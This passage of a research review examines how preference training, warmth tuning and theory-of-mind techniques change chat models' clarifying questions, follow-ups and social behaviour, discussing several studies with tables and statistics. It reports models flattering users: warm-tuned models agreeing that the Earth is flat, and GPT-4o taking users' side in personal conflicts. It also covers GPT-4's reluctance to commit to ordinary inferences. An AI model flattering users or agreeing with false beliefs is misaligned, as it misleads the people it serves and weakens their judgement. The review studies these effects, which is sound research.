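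Some of the gap in acknowledgements comes from the scoring. Each message got at most one label, and it counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else. People often send a bare "I see", while a chat model tends to say that it understands and then give advice, which wouldn't count. The gap in clarifications is harder to explain this way.

Frequency is also an incomplete measure, since a model that asked a question at every turn would be irritating. The researchers therefore used Cohen's kappa to measure whether the model used an act at the same points as the human expert. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.11 for follow-ups and acknowledgements and almost zero for clarifications. Pairs of therapists and counsellors who independently continued the same support conversations scored about 0.3 to 0.5. Professionals often differ on when to ask, so a score near 1 is not a realistic target for a model.

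### What changes during preference training

To find out which stage of training causes the gap, Shaikh and colleagues trained Mistral 7B with supervised tuning and saved ten versions during the process. Starting from the version that agreed best with the human experts, they continued with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which a language model supplied the preferences, and saved ten more. They ran the emotional support test on each version.

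Agreement with the human experts showed no trend during supervised tuning but fell over the course of DPO. The correlations between DPO training steps and agreement were −0.70 for follow-ups, −0.89 for acknowledgements and −0.78 for clarifications.

The researchers also tested Llama 7B models that another group had trained on human feedback, using either DPO or PPO. The table shows the percentage of messages in which each model used an act, and the model's agreement with the human experts, measured by kappa. The kappas in the first row measure agreement between two people.

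| | Follow-up: rate | Follow-up: kappa | Acknowledgement: rate | Acknowledgement: kappa | Clarification: rate | Clarification: kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 27.9 | 0.36 | 12.9 | 0.30 | 3.1 | 0.48 |
| Mistral, supervised | 20.0 | 0.18 | 12.1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.12 |
| Mistral, DPO | 16.0 | 0.15 | 19.1 | 0.19 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| Llama, supervised | 15.2 | 0.19 | 16.7 | 0.29 | 2.2 | 0.14 |
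| Llama, DPO | 11.2 | 0.12 | 16.1 | 0.18 | 2.1 | 0.05 |
| Llama, PPO | 12.1 | 0.13 | 14.1 | 0.20 | 2.6 | 0.07 |

In the results of Shaikh and colleagues, preference training made the timing of grounding acts less human. Agreement with people on when to use each act fell in all nine comparisons. The results don't fully support their conclusion that preference training reduces grounding acts whatever the model or method, because only follow-up questions became rarer in every case. After DPO, Mistral used more acknowledgements than before, and more than the human supporters did. Its clarifications also became more frequent, though by less than the margin of error, and Llama's rose slightly after PPO.

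Even this conclusion has weak points. The ten DPO versions come from one training run, so each is very similar to the one before, and any steady drift would produce a strong correlation. Another run might drift less. For Mistral, the changes in kappa over DPO are also within the margins of error. And because the researchers started DPO from the best of ten supervised versions, its score was probably partly luck, which would make a later fall more likely.

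The Llama results make chance a less likely explanation, because agreement fell by roughly 40% on average after both DPO and PPO in models that others had trained on different data. Those data came from people, so an AI judge's preferences cannot be the only cause.

The preference data may help explain this. In UltraFeedback, 13.77% of preferred answers contain a question, compared with 18.35% of rejected ones. If questions occur independently in the two answers of a pair, an answer with a question beats one without a question about 42% of the time. This disadvantage is moderate, but training applies it over many thousands of pairs.

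The count includes every kind of question, even "Would you like more detail?" at the end of an answer. The rejected answers could also be worse for other reasons. To isolate the effect, researchers could remove the pairs in which the rejected answer contains a question, repeat the training, and see whether the timing still gets worse.

Prompting partly helps. When the researchers told GPT-3.5 to ask clarifying and follow-up questions where needed, but not to overdo it, its follow-ups rose from 10.8% to 42.3% of messages, far above the human rate of 27.9%. Shaikh and colleagues take this as a sign that prompting alone can't close the gap. But agreement on follow-ups also rose, from 0.12 to 0.26, so the model placed many of the extra questions sensibly. Agreement on clarifications stayed around zero.

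### Clarifying questions in newer assistants

All these models date from 2023 or early 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the training experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Later work has broadened the measurement. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), for example, counts the grounding acts of both people and models in actual chats. But only a comparison of training stages can show whether preference training still has this effect.

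Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Is That Clear?* that assistants increasingly ask clarifying questions before they answer. The low rates for GPT-3.5 are therefore probably out of date, though we can infer little from this about whether newer models ask at the right moments.

Asking more often can also make users less critical of the answers. In the same study, 180 people made everyday decisions with an assistant, such as choosing earbuds or a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Those people felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers that broke one of the stated requirements. If raters reward the feeling of being understood, preference training could teach a model to ask questions to produce that feeling, whether or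 not the answers improve.

### Labelling a question by the answer it leads to

Annotators, like Arena voters, usually have to judge a clarifying question before they see what it leads to. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, propose that annotators wait one more exchange before choosing.

Suppose that two people ask who won the football championship, and one means American football while the other means soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies one of the two, so it scores 0.5. If the model instead asks which sport they mean, each person replies, and the model answers each of them separately. The question's score is the share of people who end up with the answer they wanted:

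score = (1/k) × Σ match(answer given to person i, answer person i wanted)

With *k* = 2, the score is 1 if the model gets both answers right, and the question becomes the preferred response. If the model gets one wrong, the score is 0.5, which ties with the direct answer. The direct answer is preferred in a tie so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

Zhang, Knox and Choi used simulated people to produce these labels, and trained three small models with DPO. The test consisted of 1,960 short factual questions, 1,172 of them ambiguous. The table shows F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how well the model's answers match the set of answers that people wanted:

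| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, ordinary preferences | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, labels after the next answer | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, labels after the next answer | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

The ordinary preferences came from a reward model, trained on 3.8 million comparisons of single responses, that ranked the candidate questions. The later labels beat these preferences by 4.4 to 5.6 points, but the ordinary preferences did little harm. They improved one model by 2.4 points and changed the other two by less than one. This doesn't contradict the UltraFeedback results, because the reward model here compared questions only with other questions, never with direct answers.

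Part of the improvement may come from hints in the simulated person's replies. On questions with only one right answer, where there should be nothing to clarify, Llama-2-7B scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 with the later labels. Zhang, Knox and Choi take this to mean that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. But the simulated person knows the answer from the start. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, yet a reply can strongly hint at the answer without stating it. A real person who asks who won the championship can't give such hints, so the method would probably help less in practice.

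The method also did better at teaching models what to ask than when to ask. When free to choose, Llama-2-7B asked or answered in line with human labels of ambiguity on 53.7% of questions. Choosing at random, with the same share of direct answers, would achieve 52.1%, and a separate model trained only to decide whether to ask reached 59.0%. Llama-2-7B beat random choice by more, 61.9% to 55.4%, on a measure that takes account of what the model knows. This measure credits it for answering directly when the question is clear and its answer would be right. But the method only slightly improved the timing of questions, which is what got worse in the experiments on grounding.

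The idea would be harder to apply to the job-seeker because there is no list of correct answers, so somebody has to judge whether the advice is better. A simulated user could reply to "Has anyone written back?" with "No, not one," and the model could then suggest a new opening paragraph. A rater would compare that whole exchange with the page of proofreading tips. The user's satisfaction would be a risky guide, because people who had answered clarifying questions checked the results less carefully.

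### Training for warmth

The Arena votes for very positive answers suggest that preference data can also reward a friendly tone. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested the effect of training for warmth alone.

Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies to sound warmer while keeping the same content, and used supervised tuning to train five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies. This isn't preference training, but it isolates warmth, which preference training may increase along with other qualities. The models then answered questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

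The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets. The increase averaged 7.4 percentage points, ranging from 4.9 on general knowledge to 8.6 on medicine. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than these averages. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, and to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down says that the Earth is flat. The original model corrects this, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

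Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, and these did about as well as the original models or better. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but accounting for length reduced the average increase in errors only from 7.4 to 7.0 points. Instructing ordinary models to be warm had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

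The warm models mostly kept their scores on MMLU and on a test of school maths, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the problem. Only the smallest model dropped substantially, by 8.6 points on MMLU.

A good listener can comfort someone who is sad without agreeing that the Earth is flat. The training examples taught the models a warm tone but did not show them how to disagree warmly, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest adding examples that do. Until somebody tests this, we can't rule out that the trade-off comes from this way of training rather than from warmth itself, and that better examples would remove much of it.

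### GPT-4's reluctance to commit

Training can also make a model too cautious about saying what other people think. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan, Albergo and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-70B with people on five kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or beat people on false beliefs, hints, irony and stories about misleading behaviour. It did worse than people only on faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it.

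In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa calls them horrible and hopes Jill will replace them. The test question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The expected answer is no, but GPT-4 typically replied that the story didn't make this clear. The two GPT models answered that the speaker knew in only two of 349 responses.

The researchers then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, and GPT-4 got every item right. It could make the inference but did not commit to it when asked directly. When the researchers changed the stories to suggest that the speaker did know, GPT-4's answers moved in that direction, so it wasn't just attributing ignorance by habit. Llama-2-70B had beaten people on the original faux pas test, but it didn't distinguish the stories that implied knowledge from neutral ones, so its high score was misleading.

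Strachan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's caution may come from training to reduce false statements. This is plausible, but they couldn't test it because they had no access to earlier stages of the model. GPT-4's answer is also defensible, since readers are never told what Lisa knew. People give the expected answer because they assume that a friend wouldn't deliberately insult new curtains. Refusing to make such assumptions is often unhelpful in conversation but might be right in a legal statement.

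If the explanation is correct, training made GPT-4 more cautious, whereas the crowdworkers in the study by Hosking and colleagues favoured assertive text. The effect of preference training on social behaviour therefore depends on what the developer tells raters to reward and on what the raters notice.

### Test scores and conduct in the same model

The gains in explaining speakers' intentions and the losses in timing can both be real, because the tasks differ. Yu and colleagues tell the model that a reply has an intention behind it and ask for an explanation. In the support conversations, the model isn't told that something is unclear and has to decide whether to ask or to answer. DPO can improve explanations by favouring full, confident answers, but the same tendency can lead a model to give advice when it should have asked a question. After preference training, a model could therefore score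 higher on a test of pragmatics and behave worse in conversation.

No experiment described here measured both effects in the same model. The warmth study comes closest, since its models kept their general test scores while agreeing with more false beliefs, but it used supervised tuning rather than preference training. A direct test would be fairly easy because the OLMo-2 models are publicly available after each stage of training. Researchers could use the recorded support conversations to test whether the stage whose models win 77% to 92% of comparisons on explaining intentions also makes them worse at choosing when to ask.

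## Studies with live users

People who talk to a model about their own problem know what they meant and what kind of help they wanted, while an outside judge can only guess. Studies with live users can therefore check whether people notice when a model gets better at understanding them. Some also measure how the conversation affected the user, which preference votes don't measure.

### Techniques that raise theory-of-mind scores

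Researchers have developed many techniques to improve language models on story-based tests of theory of mind. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, applied four of them to GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested whether the models also did better in conversation:

- Foresee and reflect: a prompt that tells the model to work out the user's underlying goal, predict follow-up questions and include whatever would help.
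- Perspective-taking: a prompt that tells the model to infer what the user knows, wants and may have misunderstood.
- Supervised tuning on theory-of-mind stories with the right answers.
- Reinforcement learning on similar stories, for Llama only.

The researchers turned one character in each training story into "I" to make the stories more like conversation. In one story, the narrator leaves a hotel lobby and comes back, and Liam then moves a silver letter opener from a desk drawer to a briefcase in the lobby. The model has to say which room the narrator thinks Liam will search for the letter opener, and the correct answer is the lobby. A model could learn to answer such questions without getting better at noticing, for example, that a user has had no reply from forty employers.

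The table shows how each version differed from the unmodified model on a first-person form of Hi-ToM, conversations about exam questions, and two sets of counselling dialogues. The last column is the average rank live users gave each version, out of four for GPT-4o and five for Llama, where 1 is best.

| Version | Hi-ToM, % points | Exam conversations, % points | Counselling, 10-point scale | Emotional support, 10-point scale | Users' average rank |
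|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, unmodified | | | | | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o, foresee and reflect | +1.7 | +0.25 | +0.21 | +0.18 | 2.48 |
| GPT-4o, perspective-taking | +2.3 | −0.55 | +0.21 | +0.06 | 2.43 |
| GPT-4o, supervised tuning | +3.0 | +0.13 | +0.03 | +0.11 | 2.56 |
| Llama, unmodified | | | | | 3.09 |
| Llama, foresee and reflect | +5.3 | −0.40 | +0.02 | +0.05 | 2.97 |
| Llama, perspective-taking | +4.0 | −1.53 | +0.12 | +0.08 | 2.88 |
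| Llama, supervised tuning | +4.6 | −1.76 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 2.98 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | not reported | −0.57 | +0.01 | −0.06 | 3.08 |

Most of the gains on Hi-ToM are small, and the test has only 1,200 questions, so some of GPT-4o's gains could be due to chance. On ToMi, another set of stories, perspective-taking slightly lowered both models' scores. Reinforcement learning had a much larger effect there, raising Llama's accuracy from 60.5% to 80.6%.

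### Exam questions and counselling

The exam conversations come from ChatBench, which turns MMLU questions into dialogues and counts how often the user and the model reach the right answer together. Gong and colleagues simulated the users. None of the techniques significantly improved results on these conversations or on two other tasks, editing documents and writing code. The only significant change was a 6.55-point drop in physics for Llama after supervised tuning. With 42 comparisons, one such result could easily occur by chance.

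Exam questions may be poorly suited to measuring the benefits of theory of mind. A physics problem usually contains everything needed to solve it, so a model gains little by working out what the user believes.

The counselling dialogues provide less direct evidence. The grades cover seven qualities, including listening, empathy, safety, and ethics and boundaries. With either prompt, GPT-4o's average rose from 7.37 to 7.58, the largest gain in the study. Llama's results were mixed. Its grades for ethics and boundaries fell after reinforcement learning, by 0.35 in one set of dialogues and 0.40 in the other, and they also fell after supervised tuning.

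An LLM judge almost certainly gave these grades. Gong and colleagues do not name the judge, but they took the metrics from *MentalChat16K* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini Pro 1.0 graded each answer from 1 to 10. That study also used four human evaluators, but they only ranked competing answers to 50 questions. They were a postdoctoral researcher and three master's students, with expertise in computer science and medicine, not counselling. The improvement in counselling is therefore close to a preference score itself, and shows that a judge found the answers slightly more empathetic.

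The counselling grades also don't follow the gains on theory-of-mind tests. Supervised tuning raised GPT-4o's Hi-ToM score the most and its counselling grade the least. Reinforcement learning gave Llama 20 more points on ToMi but hardly changed its counselling grades. The prompts improved the grades more, but they also contain general advice about writing good answers. The foresee-and-reflect prompt, for example, includes instructions to be comprehensive and to keep a "helpful, engaging, and supportive tone", which could lead a judge to give higher grades even if the model understood the user no better.

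### What a hundred users noticed

Gong and colleagues then recruited 100 people online, 50 for each model. Each person chose one of six topics that mattered to them, such as a breakup, a job crisis or trouble sleeping, and had a three-round conversation. In every round, they saw an anonymous response from each version of the model and ranked the responses from best to worst. The conversation continued from the response they liked best.

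The average ranks were almost equal. Gong and colleagues describe a consistent but not significant preference for the improved models, yet users ranked GPT-4o slightly lower after supervised tuning than without it. The Llama version trained with reinforcement learning, which had the largest known gain on a story test, came first in 11.3% of rankings, compared with 19.2% for unmodified Llama. The two had about the same average rank, so users put the reinforcement-learning version in the middle more often.

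To measure how far people agreed, the researchers used Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings cancel out completely and 1 when everybody gives the same ranking. It was 0.015 for GPT-4o (p = 0.52) and 0.004 for Llama (p = 0.94). We can convert W into the average correlation between two people's rankings. For *n* people,

average correlation = (n × W − 1) / (n − 1)

With 50 people and a Kendall's W of 0.0152, the average rank correlation between pairs of people is (50 × 0.0152 − 1) / 49, or about −0.005. For Llama it is about −0.016. Knowing how one person ranked the versions would therefore not help predict how another ranked them.

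This rules out a large shared preference, but not a modest one. Gong and colleagues calculated that their sample of fifty people was large enough to detect a W of 0.10. If one version of GPT-4o were better than three equally good others, and each person contributed one ranking, the better version would have to beat each of the others about 67% of the time for the study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. That would be a lead of about 125 points in the Arena, more than three times the recent gap between first and fifteenth place, so the study could easily have missed an improvement that would decide which model ranks first there.

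### Why users may not have noticed

The gains may have been too small for users to notice. Someone reading four long responses about sleep might miss an average increase of 0.21 on a ten-point scale across seven qualities. Gong and colleagues suggest that models already understand users well enough for most of these conversations, which would make small improvements even harder to see. This explanation fits the reinforcement learning result for Llama less well, because Llama's gain on ToMi was large.

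The techniques may also have failed to carry over to conversation. Stories about letter openers train literal theory of mind, but users need a model that adapts to them. Some users' comments support this. One complained that the models "just jump into solutions" when they should "ask questions like a computer tech would". Others were annoyed to get advice they had already tried, or thought that suggesting professional help because they had said they felt down was "overkill". If every version made these mistakes, users had little reason to prefer one over another.

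It's also possible that the models did understand users better, but users didn't prefer them for it. Gong and colleagues point out that some people liked sympathy before advice, while others found it long-winded and preferred a list of things to do. Preferences also varied by topic. Of the GPT-4o versions, users liked the unmodified model best for breakups and the one with supervised tuning best for job crises.

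But differences in taste can't fully explain the lack of agreement. A model that could tell what each person wanted would give sympathy to one and a list to another, and both would rank it first. If no version stood out, either none was much better than the others at telling what users wanted, or users based their rankings on something else.

The study can't separate these explanations because it has no independent measure of how well each version understood its users. Hi-ToM measures understanding of stories, the counselling grades come from other conversations, and the rankings measure preference. Researchers could privately ask users before each conversation what they hoped to get from it. Someone who didn't know which version wrote each response could then check whether it addressed that need. If all versions did equally well, the techniques would not have carried over to live conversations.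 If one version did clearly better but users ranked it no higher, the preference rankings would have failed to reflect the improvement.

The design may also have hidden some of the benefit, because all versions continued from the same preferred response. Suppose one version asks, "How long has this been going on?" and the user ranks it first. In the next round, every version can use the user's answer, so the version that asked has no further advantage. If the user prefers another version's page of advice, the question is never answered.

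### Training on users' mistaken beliefs

Some evidence suggests that a different kind of training can improve the help a model gives. *Beyond Words* (Ruan, Wang et al., 2026) tested models on cases where the user has misunderstood the situation. In one, a home cook making Chinese hot pot tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water, thinking it works like a stock cube. When the paste won't dissolve, the cook assumes it needs more heat or stirring. InternLM, a small model, suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it dissolve, while GPT-5 explained that the paste is for a dipping sauce.

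Like the job-seeker who asks for a grammar check, the cook describes the wrong problem.

The researchers' benchmark, SynchToM, has 390 such cases about software, education, culture and personal preferences. Each case records up to ten steps that a simulated user took. The model has to identify the user's mistaken belief, describe the user's background and outlook, and propose a solution. Another model, Qwen3-32B, grades all three answers.

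Ruan and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 6,522 similar cases. The table gives the change in its scores, out of 100, when it saw all ten steps:

| Subject | Solution | User's belief | User's profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences | +2.4 | +1.6 | −2.1 |
| Culture | +6.2 | −0.6 | −6.5 |
| Software | +2.4 | +6.2 | +0.4 |
| Education | +2.7 | +4.0 | −2.2 |

The solutions improved in all four subjects, including culture, which was not in the training data. But when the model saw none of the steps, its solutions got worse in two subjects, and the score for culture fell from 23.8 to 13.6.

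The gains don't clearly come from better theory of mind. Solutions improved most in culture, where the model got worse at describing users and no better at identifying what they believed. In software, it got much better at identifying beliefs, but its solutions improved only a little. The training reward also weighted the solution at 0.4 and the belief and profile at 0.25 each, so the model may have learned to write better solutions directly. Training another copy with a reward for solutions alone would show how much the belief and profile rewards contribute.

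In a separate experiment, Ruan and colleagues gave three models a description of the user's belief and profile. The models' solutions improved when the description was correct and got worse when it came from another user. This is better evidence that information about a user's beliefs is useful. But a correct description can give away much of the answer, for example by stating that the cook has mistaken a dipping sauce for soup stock.

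*Beyond Words* makes it more plausible that the techniques Gong and colleagues tested failed because they trained models on the wrong task. It offers no evidence on whether users reward better understanding, because it involved no live users and collected no preference ratings.

### Feeling understood by a cooking partner

In an earlier experiment, people noticed the difference but the outcome didn't improve, the opposite of what Gong and colleagues found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people play a cooking game with an agent based on GPT-4o mini. The two players shared a narrow kitchen and prepared burgers under time pressure. They earned 15 to 25 points per burger and lost 10 for a missed or wrong order.

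The agent had a theory-of-mind module that the researchers could switch off. At regular intervals, it summarised the person's habits and plans, such as a tendency to prepare ingredients before assembling anything, and the agent adjusted its own work to fit. Each of the 68 people in the final sample played three games with the module on and three with it off, without knowing which agent had it. Who could send messages varied between groups. The table shows the average of each person's best score:

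| Who could send messages | Module off | Module on |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module lowered the average score, weighted by group size, by 0.2 points, which is practically no change. But people agreed more strongly with the statement "I feel the agent understands me" when the module was on. The difference was about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.336, p < 0.001).

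The module may still have worked. In games with a scripted partner, the agent averaged 136 points with it and 115.5 without it. Zhang and colleagues call this a significant improvement, but there were only ten games of each kind. With the standard deviations they report, a standard t-test gives a p-value of about 0.12, so the gain could be due to chance. If the gain is real, people may have cancelled it out by adapting to whichever agent they had, which a scripted partner can't do. For example, a person who sees the agent fetching lettuce can go and cook the beef.

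People said they felt understood when the agent's actions fitted theirs and it didn't repeat work they were already doing. That is a reasonable sign of understanding, and their ratings reflected it even though they rarely exchanged messages. This is some evidence that people's judgements are sensitive to theory of mind. But when asked which agent understood them better, which they worked better with and which they preferred, almost every person named the same agent all three times. Feeling understood may therefore have been part of a general impression of the agent.

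In a cooking game, the score is an obvious measure of whether the partnership worked. The job-seeker has nothing like it during the conversation.

### Clarifying questions and unchecked answers

*Is That Clear?* reports an experiment on clarifying questions in which Zheng and colleagues prepared the assistant's text in advance to control the quality of the answers. This let them compare how people felt about an answer with how carefully they checked it. Each of the 180 people saw three answers, two of which broke one of the task's stated requirements.

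| | No questions | After questions | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% | 0.039 |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% | 0.034 |
| Faulty paragraphs accepted | 57% | 66% | 0.12 |
| Faults that people named | 38% | 30% | 0.14 |

The last two differences are not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that people become worse at finding faults after clarifying questions. It does show that they accept more answers, both correct and faulty. People accepted correct answers more often than faulty ones by 22 percentage points without questions and by 24 points after them, so they told the two apart about equally well but were less demanding after questions. They also spent less time reading, 55 seconds per answer instead of 81.

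Whether this is harmful depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If ten answers in every hundred were faulty, then by these figures clarifying questions would lead people to accept about 13 or 14 more correct answers unchanged, and about one more faulty answer. That could be acceptable for choosing earbuds but not for choosing a drug dose. In the experiment, two thirds of the answers were faulty, so the harm was much greater.

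The clearest sign of misplaced confidence is that people missed more faults in the parts of a decision that the assistant had asked about. It asked about two of the three parts of each decision. When the fault was in one of those two, people accepted the faulty paragraph 72% of the time and named the fault 23% of the time. When it was in the third, they accepted the paragraph 59% of the time and named the fault 37% of the time. Both differences are significant. In a task about buying a smart lock, for example, the assistant might ask whether the user wants to install it themselves. Its answer would respect that choice but recommend a lock that takes two weeks to arrive, although the user needed it within one. Being asked about installation seems to have made people less likely to check the delivery date.

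But the questions did improve the answers in one respect, because the assistant could follow the preferences people had stated instead of picking one of the options at random. People who had answered questions asked for fewer changes based on taste, so some of their extra satisfaction was justified. Zheng and colleagues can't tell how much of the effect comes from being asked and how much from getting a more personal answer. To separate the two, researchers could give both groups answers that fit their preferences, but ask only one group about those preferences in the chat.

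Participants who had answered clarifying questions did not differ significantly from the other group on three general questions about trust in the assistant. However, they were more confident about using the answer they received, felt less need to double-check it, and gave the assistant a higher satisfaction rating (5.3 out of 7, compared with 4.9). A preference score based on such ratings would be higher when the assistant asked clarifying questions, but it would not show that people had checked the answers less.

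### Advice that takes the user's side

Asking clarifying questions is socially competent, but users can also reward a failure of social competence. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found this when they studied advice on personal conflicts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. The raters and voters in earlier studies only mildly preferred sycophantic responses, but most of them were not judging advice about their own lives.

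In the main experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict, such as a time they had excluded somebody or interfered in someone else's business, and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" for half of the participants, and as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable for the other half. Afterwards, participants rated the model and said how far they agreed that they should apologise, do something to make things better, or change something about themselves.

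People who talked to the agreeable model rated its responses 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use it again. They also trusted it more to be capable and moral. But they felt 25% more in the right about the conflict and were 10% less willing to repair it.

The gap in quality was 0.46 points on a seven-point scale. Its margin of error implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a random rating of the agreeable model is higher than a random rating of the critical one about 59% of the time. In the Arena, winning 59% of votes corresponds to a lead of about 63 points. Arena votes might turn out differently, though, because each person in the experiment used only one of the models, and someone who sees both answers side by side may realise that one of them is flattery.

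An analysis of the conversations found that the agreeable model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider their point of view, which may explain why people became less willing to make peace. Considering another person's point of view is a basic use of theory of mind, yet people rated the agreeable model higher. They also didn't seem to realise that it was taking their side. They described it as objective or fair about as often as other participants described the critical model that way.

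The researchers chose ambiguous conflicts and nobody else judged who was at fault, so some of the people who were less willing to apologise may have had nothing to apologise for. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four conflicts from an online forum whose readers had decided that the writer was in the wrong. Those who read an AI response that sided with the writer were 28% less willing to repair the relationship than those who read one that agreed with the forum, and again rated the response 9% higher. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) published the work in *Science* under the same title, with three experiments and 2,405 people in total, and again found less willingness to repair conflicts. All these results concern what people said they would do, and the researchers did not check whether anyone apologised.

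The live experiment also had no neutral comparison. One model always defended the user and the other always criticised them, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism. The flattering model was realistic, since Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary commercial models endorse users' actions about as often. The critical model was less realistic. A good adviser would side with some users and challenge others, depending on what had happened. Nobody in the live experiment talked to a model like that, and users might have rated it at least as highly as the flattering one.

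## Evidence from deployed systems and public leaderboards

Chat logs record how people use an assistant for their own purposes, including how often they have to correct it. Company reports on new releases are also useful when they include both user ratings and tests of the model's behavior.

### Corrections and follow-up questions in chat logs

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* compares people's chats with language models to conversations between people. The chats come from Bing Chat and WildChat, whose users got free access to OpenAI models in return for sharing their conversations. The human conversations come from MultiWOZ, in which one person plays an assistant and helps another with tasks such as booking a hotel.

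The researchers labelled each message by how it affects shared understanding. Some messages move the conversation forward, such as acknowledgements and follow-up questions. Clarifications and overresponses, which give more than the other person reasonably asked for, deal with uncertainty. Other messages respond to a misunderstanding. In a repair, the user corrects the assistant directly ("I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python"). In a reformulation, the user rewords the request, and in a restart, the user opens a new session and tries again.

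GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 108 messages from 30 conversations and reached a kappa of 0.71 after discussing their disagreements. GPT-4o-mini had an average F1 score of 0.75 against their final labels, where 1 is perfect. The rates for clarifications and follow-ups are rough, because only seven of the 108 messages were clarifications and the researchers had often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up.

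Repairs and reformulations made up 23% of users' messages to language models, compared with 7% of users' messages in the human conversations. The paper gives 18% for repairs and 5% for reformulations, but these two figures may be swapped, because it also describes a restart rate of 10.7% as higher than the repair rate. The restart rate is the share of WildChat sessions that began with the user correcting or rephrasing a request from the previous 30 minutes.

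Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% right after another such message. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. The researchers describe this as failures compounding, but harder requests would need several corrections even if one failure didn't cause the next.

Users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the language models did, whereas users in the human conversations asked only 1.7 times as many as their assistants. Some of this gap is expected, because users and assistants have different roles. Requests such as "Can you make it longer?" count as follow-ups, and a user can make many of them about one story while the assistant may need nothing more from the user. An assistant who books hotels, however, has to ask about dates and guests, so a ratio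 of 1.7 is not the right target for a chat model.

The claim that language models clarify three times less often than people compares the models, which clarified in 2% of their messages, with their users, who clarified in 6% of theirs. The people who played assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of their messages. The models may still have asked too little, since their users had to correct them more often.

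The difference is clearer for overresponses, which made up 45% of the language models' messages and 5% of the human assistants'. The page of proofreading tips for the job-seeker would count as an overresponse.

The logs contain no preference votes, and the results pool several OpenAI models. But a company with both logs and votes could test predictive validity by checking whether users of highly ranked models make fewer repairs. Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Arena votes are unlikely to reflect repairs directly, because most early voters decided before they had a chance to correct anything.

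### The RIFTS benchmark

The same researchers built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 opening prompts in WildChat. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to predict from the prompt alone how the user would continue after the assistant's reply, and selected prompts for which its predictions were correct and most confident. The idea is that some prompts leave out so much that the user will have to add or correct something however the assistant answers, so a good assistant would ask first.

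| What the user is likely to do next | Example prompt | Expected response | Correct, average of seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build on the answer | Name a technical blog in five characters | Follow-up question | 1.6% |
| Correct a misunderstanding | "I need to remove a heart" | Clarifying question | 2.0% |
| Clear up an uncertainty | "What causes tailbone pain?" | Clarifying question | 3.1% |
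| None of these | Convert one data type to another in Rust | Neither | 96.1% |

The GPT and Claude models scored between 24% and 27% overall, which the researchers point out is worse than the 33% expected from choosing among the three responses at random. A more informative comparison is with a model that never asks anything. It would get all 139 prompts in the last row of the test set right and the other 439 wrong, for a score of 24%. The models scored low because they almost always answered at once, including o3-mini, which reasons before it answers.

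The language models could ask questions when told to. The researchers used their prediction model to decide when to add an instruction to ask a question, and Llama-3.1-8B then scored 54%. This score probably overstates how well the method would work on other prompts, because a similar prediction model had selected the test prompts.

The expected responses are also debatable. Nobody could usefully answer "I need to remove a heart" without knowing whether the user is editing a picture, but a short list of common causes would help many people who ask about tailbone pain, and RIFTS counts that answer as wrong. The labels come from predictions of what users did after answers from OpenAI's models, not from judgements about what a good assistant would have said. Across all prompts, the prediction model scored 0.61 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

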